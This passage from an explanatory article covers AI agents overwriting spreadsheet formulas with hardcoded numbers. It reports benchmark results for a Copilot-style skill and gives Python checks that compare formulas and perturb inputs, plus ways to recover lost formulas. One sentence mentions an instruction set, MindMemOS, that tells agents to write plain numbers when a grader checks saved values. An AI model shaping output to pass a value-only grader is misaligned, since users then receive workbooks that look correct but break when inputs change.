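The skill helped the two large models but hurt two of the three small ones. The researchers think that small models leave out steps the skill doesn't spell out, while large models add them on their own. In one example, GPT-4.1-mini stopped checking once the recalculation ran without errors and never reopened the workbook to look at the cells it had edited. After the researchers rewrote the skill to make such steps explicit, GPT-5.4-mini solved 51.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 81.3%.

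These scores don't show whether the skill reduced hardcoding, because SpreadsheetBench compares values. A small model's score could fall even though it hardcoded less, if it wrote formulas as instructed but didn't recalculate them. The researchers could find out by counting the formulas in the workbooks that the agents produced with and without the skill.

Instructions can also increase hardcoding, as with the rule in *MindMemOS* to write numbers when a grader will check saved values.

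According to tmobrien's post, the tests and on-grid calculation in Microsoft's Excel agent brought "double-digit accuracy improvements" in the company's own evaluations. The post doesn't include the figures or separate the effects of the two changes, and an accuracy gain doesn't show that the agent keeps formulas.

Microsoft's *Use skills with Copilot in Excel to complete repeatable tasks* explains that users can write their own instructions, called custom skills, and save them in OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage. Someone who updates the same model every month could add a rule such as "Enter new figures only in the input section, and leave every existing formula unchanged."

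### Two checks before handing over

An agent can check its own work whether or not its tools and instructions prevented hardcoding. The first check compares the formulas before and after the edit:

```python
def formulas(path):
    book = load_workbook(path)
    return {(sheet.title, cell.coordinate): cell.value
            for sheet in book.worksheets
            for row in sheet.iter_rows()
            for cell in row if cell.data_type == "f"}

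before = formulas("profit.xlsx")
after = formulas("edited.xlsx")
print(len(before), len(after))                            # 5 6
print([c for c in before if after.get(c) != before[c]])   # []
```

The count rises from five to six because the agent added one formula. A value-only save would have reduced it to zero. But if the agent had added B12 and also typed 15000 over the formula in B8, the count would have stayed at five despite the loss. The last line would show this loss because it lists every cell whose formula has disappeared or changed, including a change from `=B9*B5` to `=B9*0.25`.

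This check can't detect when a new cell should contain a formula. If the agent had typed 7.5 into B12, the count would have stayed at five and the list would have been empty. The check also reports formulas as changed when inserting rows has only moved them.

The second check covers new cells as well. The agent changes one input, recalculates and compares the results:

```python
test = load_workbook("edited.xlsx")
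test.active["B4"] = 0.7                # cost ratio, was 0.6
test.save("test.xlsx")
recalculate("test.xlsx")
```

The table compares the results at the two cost ratios. The last column shows what the agent would find if it had typed 15000 into B8:

| Cell | Cost ratio 60% | Cost ratio 70% | 70%, with cost hardcoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Cost | 15,000 | 17,500 | 15,000 |
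| Profit | 10,000 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
| Tax | 2,500 | 1,875 | 2,500 |
| Net profit | 7,500 | 5,625 | 7,500 |
| Net profit per unit | 7.50 | 5.625 | 7.50 |

Revenue should stay the same, because it doesn't depend on the cost ratio. The other five figures should change, but none of them does in the damaged workbook.

In a large workbook, the agent may not know which cells should change when an input changes. It can find out by changing the same input in a copy of the original workbook. Any cell that changes there but not in the edited version has probably lost its link to that input. This comparison doesn't help with new cells, which the agent has to check against its own understanding of the task.

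Each test covers only the cells that depend on the changed input, so the agent should also test the price and the tax rate. In a model with dozens of inputs, it could start with those that affect the cells it edited.

The second check can also expose a wrong formula that happens to give the right number. Yen and colleagues describe a case where Claude on the web had to add up four quarters of results but selected a range that was off by one. The quarterly figures were so similar that the final answers were still correct. Changing one quarter's figure substantially would have revealed the error.

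The script doesn't need to restore the input, because the change exists only in `test.xlsx`, which the agent can delete. An agent working in an open Excel workbook has to note the old cost ratio, enter the new one, read the results and then put the old one back. It should then confirm that net profit has returned to 7,500. If the session ends before the agent restores the old ratio, the user's workbook is left with the 70% test value, so testing on a copy is safer when the agent can make one.

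### Recovering a lost formula

If the original file survives, the agent can copy the missing formulas back without undoing the rest of its work. Suppose the first check lists B8 as lost:

```python
old = load_workbook("profit.xlsx")
new = load_workbook("edited.xlsx")
new.active["B8"] = old.active["B8"].value      # =B7*B4
new.save("edited.xlsx")
```

The new price and the extra row stay in place, and cost is correct again after the next recalculation. If the agent has inserted rows since then, it has to match each formula to its new position and adjust the formula's references.

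A workbook stored online may have a version history that serves the same purpose. The user can open a version from before the edit and copy the formulas from it. Restoring the whole earlier version is simpler right after the edit, but months later it would also discard everything people have entered since. A file that someone emailed or uploaded to an agent may have no history, so the script never saves over the original.

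Without an older copy, nobody can work out the formula from the number. Suppose B8 contains only 12000. The owner may have calculated cost as 60% of revenue, with `=B7*B4`. But the business might instead pay 12 for each unit, with that figure in D2, and the formula could have been `=B3*D2`. Both fit the original inputs:

| Inputs | Cost from `=B7*B4` | Cost from `=B3*D2` |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12,000 | 12,000 |
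| Units fall to 900 | 10,800 | 10,800 |
| Price rises to 25 | 15,000 | 12,000 |
| Cost ratio rises to 70% | 14,000 | 12,000 |

The formulas give the same result even when the number of units changes, so testing a repaired workbook with different sales volumes wouldn't show that someone had chosen the wrong formula.

Other evidence can narrow the choice. The label "Cost ratio" suggests the first formula. An old printout with a price of 25 and a cost of 15,000 would rule out the second, if the other inputs were the same. In a column of similar formulas, the neighbouring cells usually show what is missing. The log of the agent's session may contain the exact formula, if the agent displayed the cell before overwriting it. If the agent still can't tell which formula is right, it should ask the owner or mark the rebuilt formula as a guess so that the next person knows to check it.
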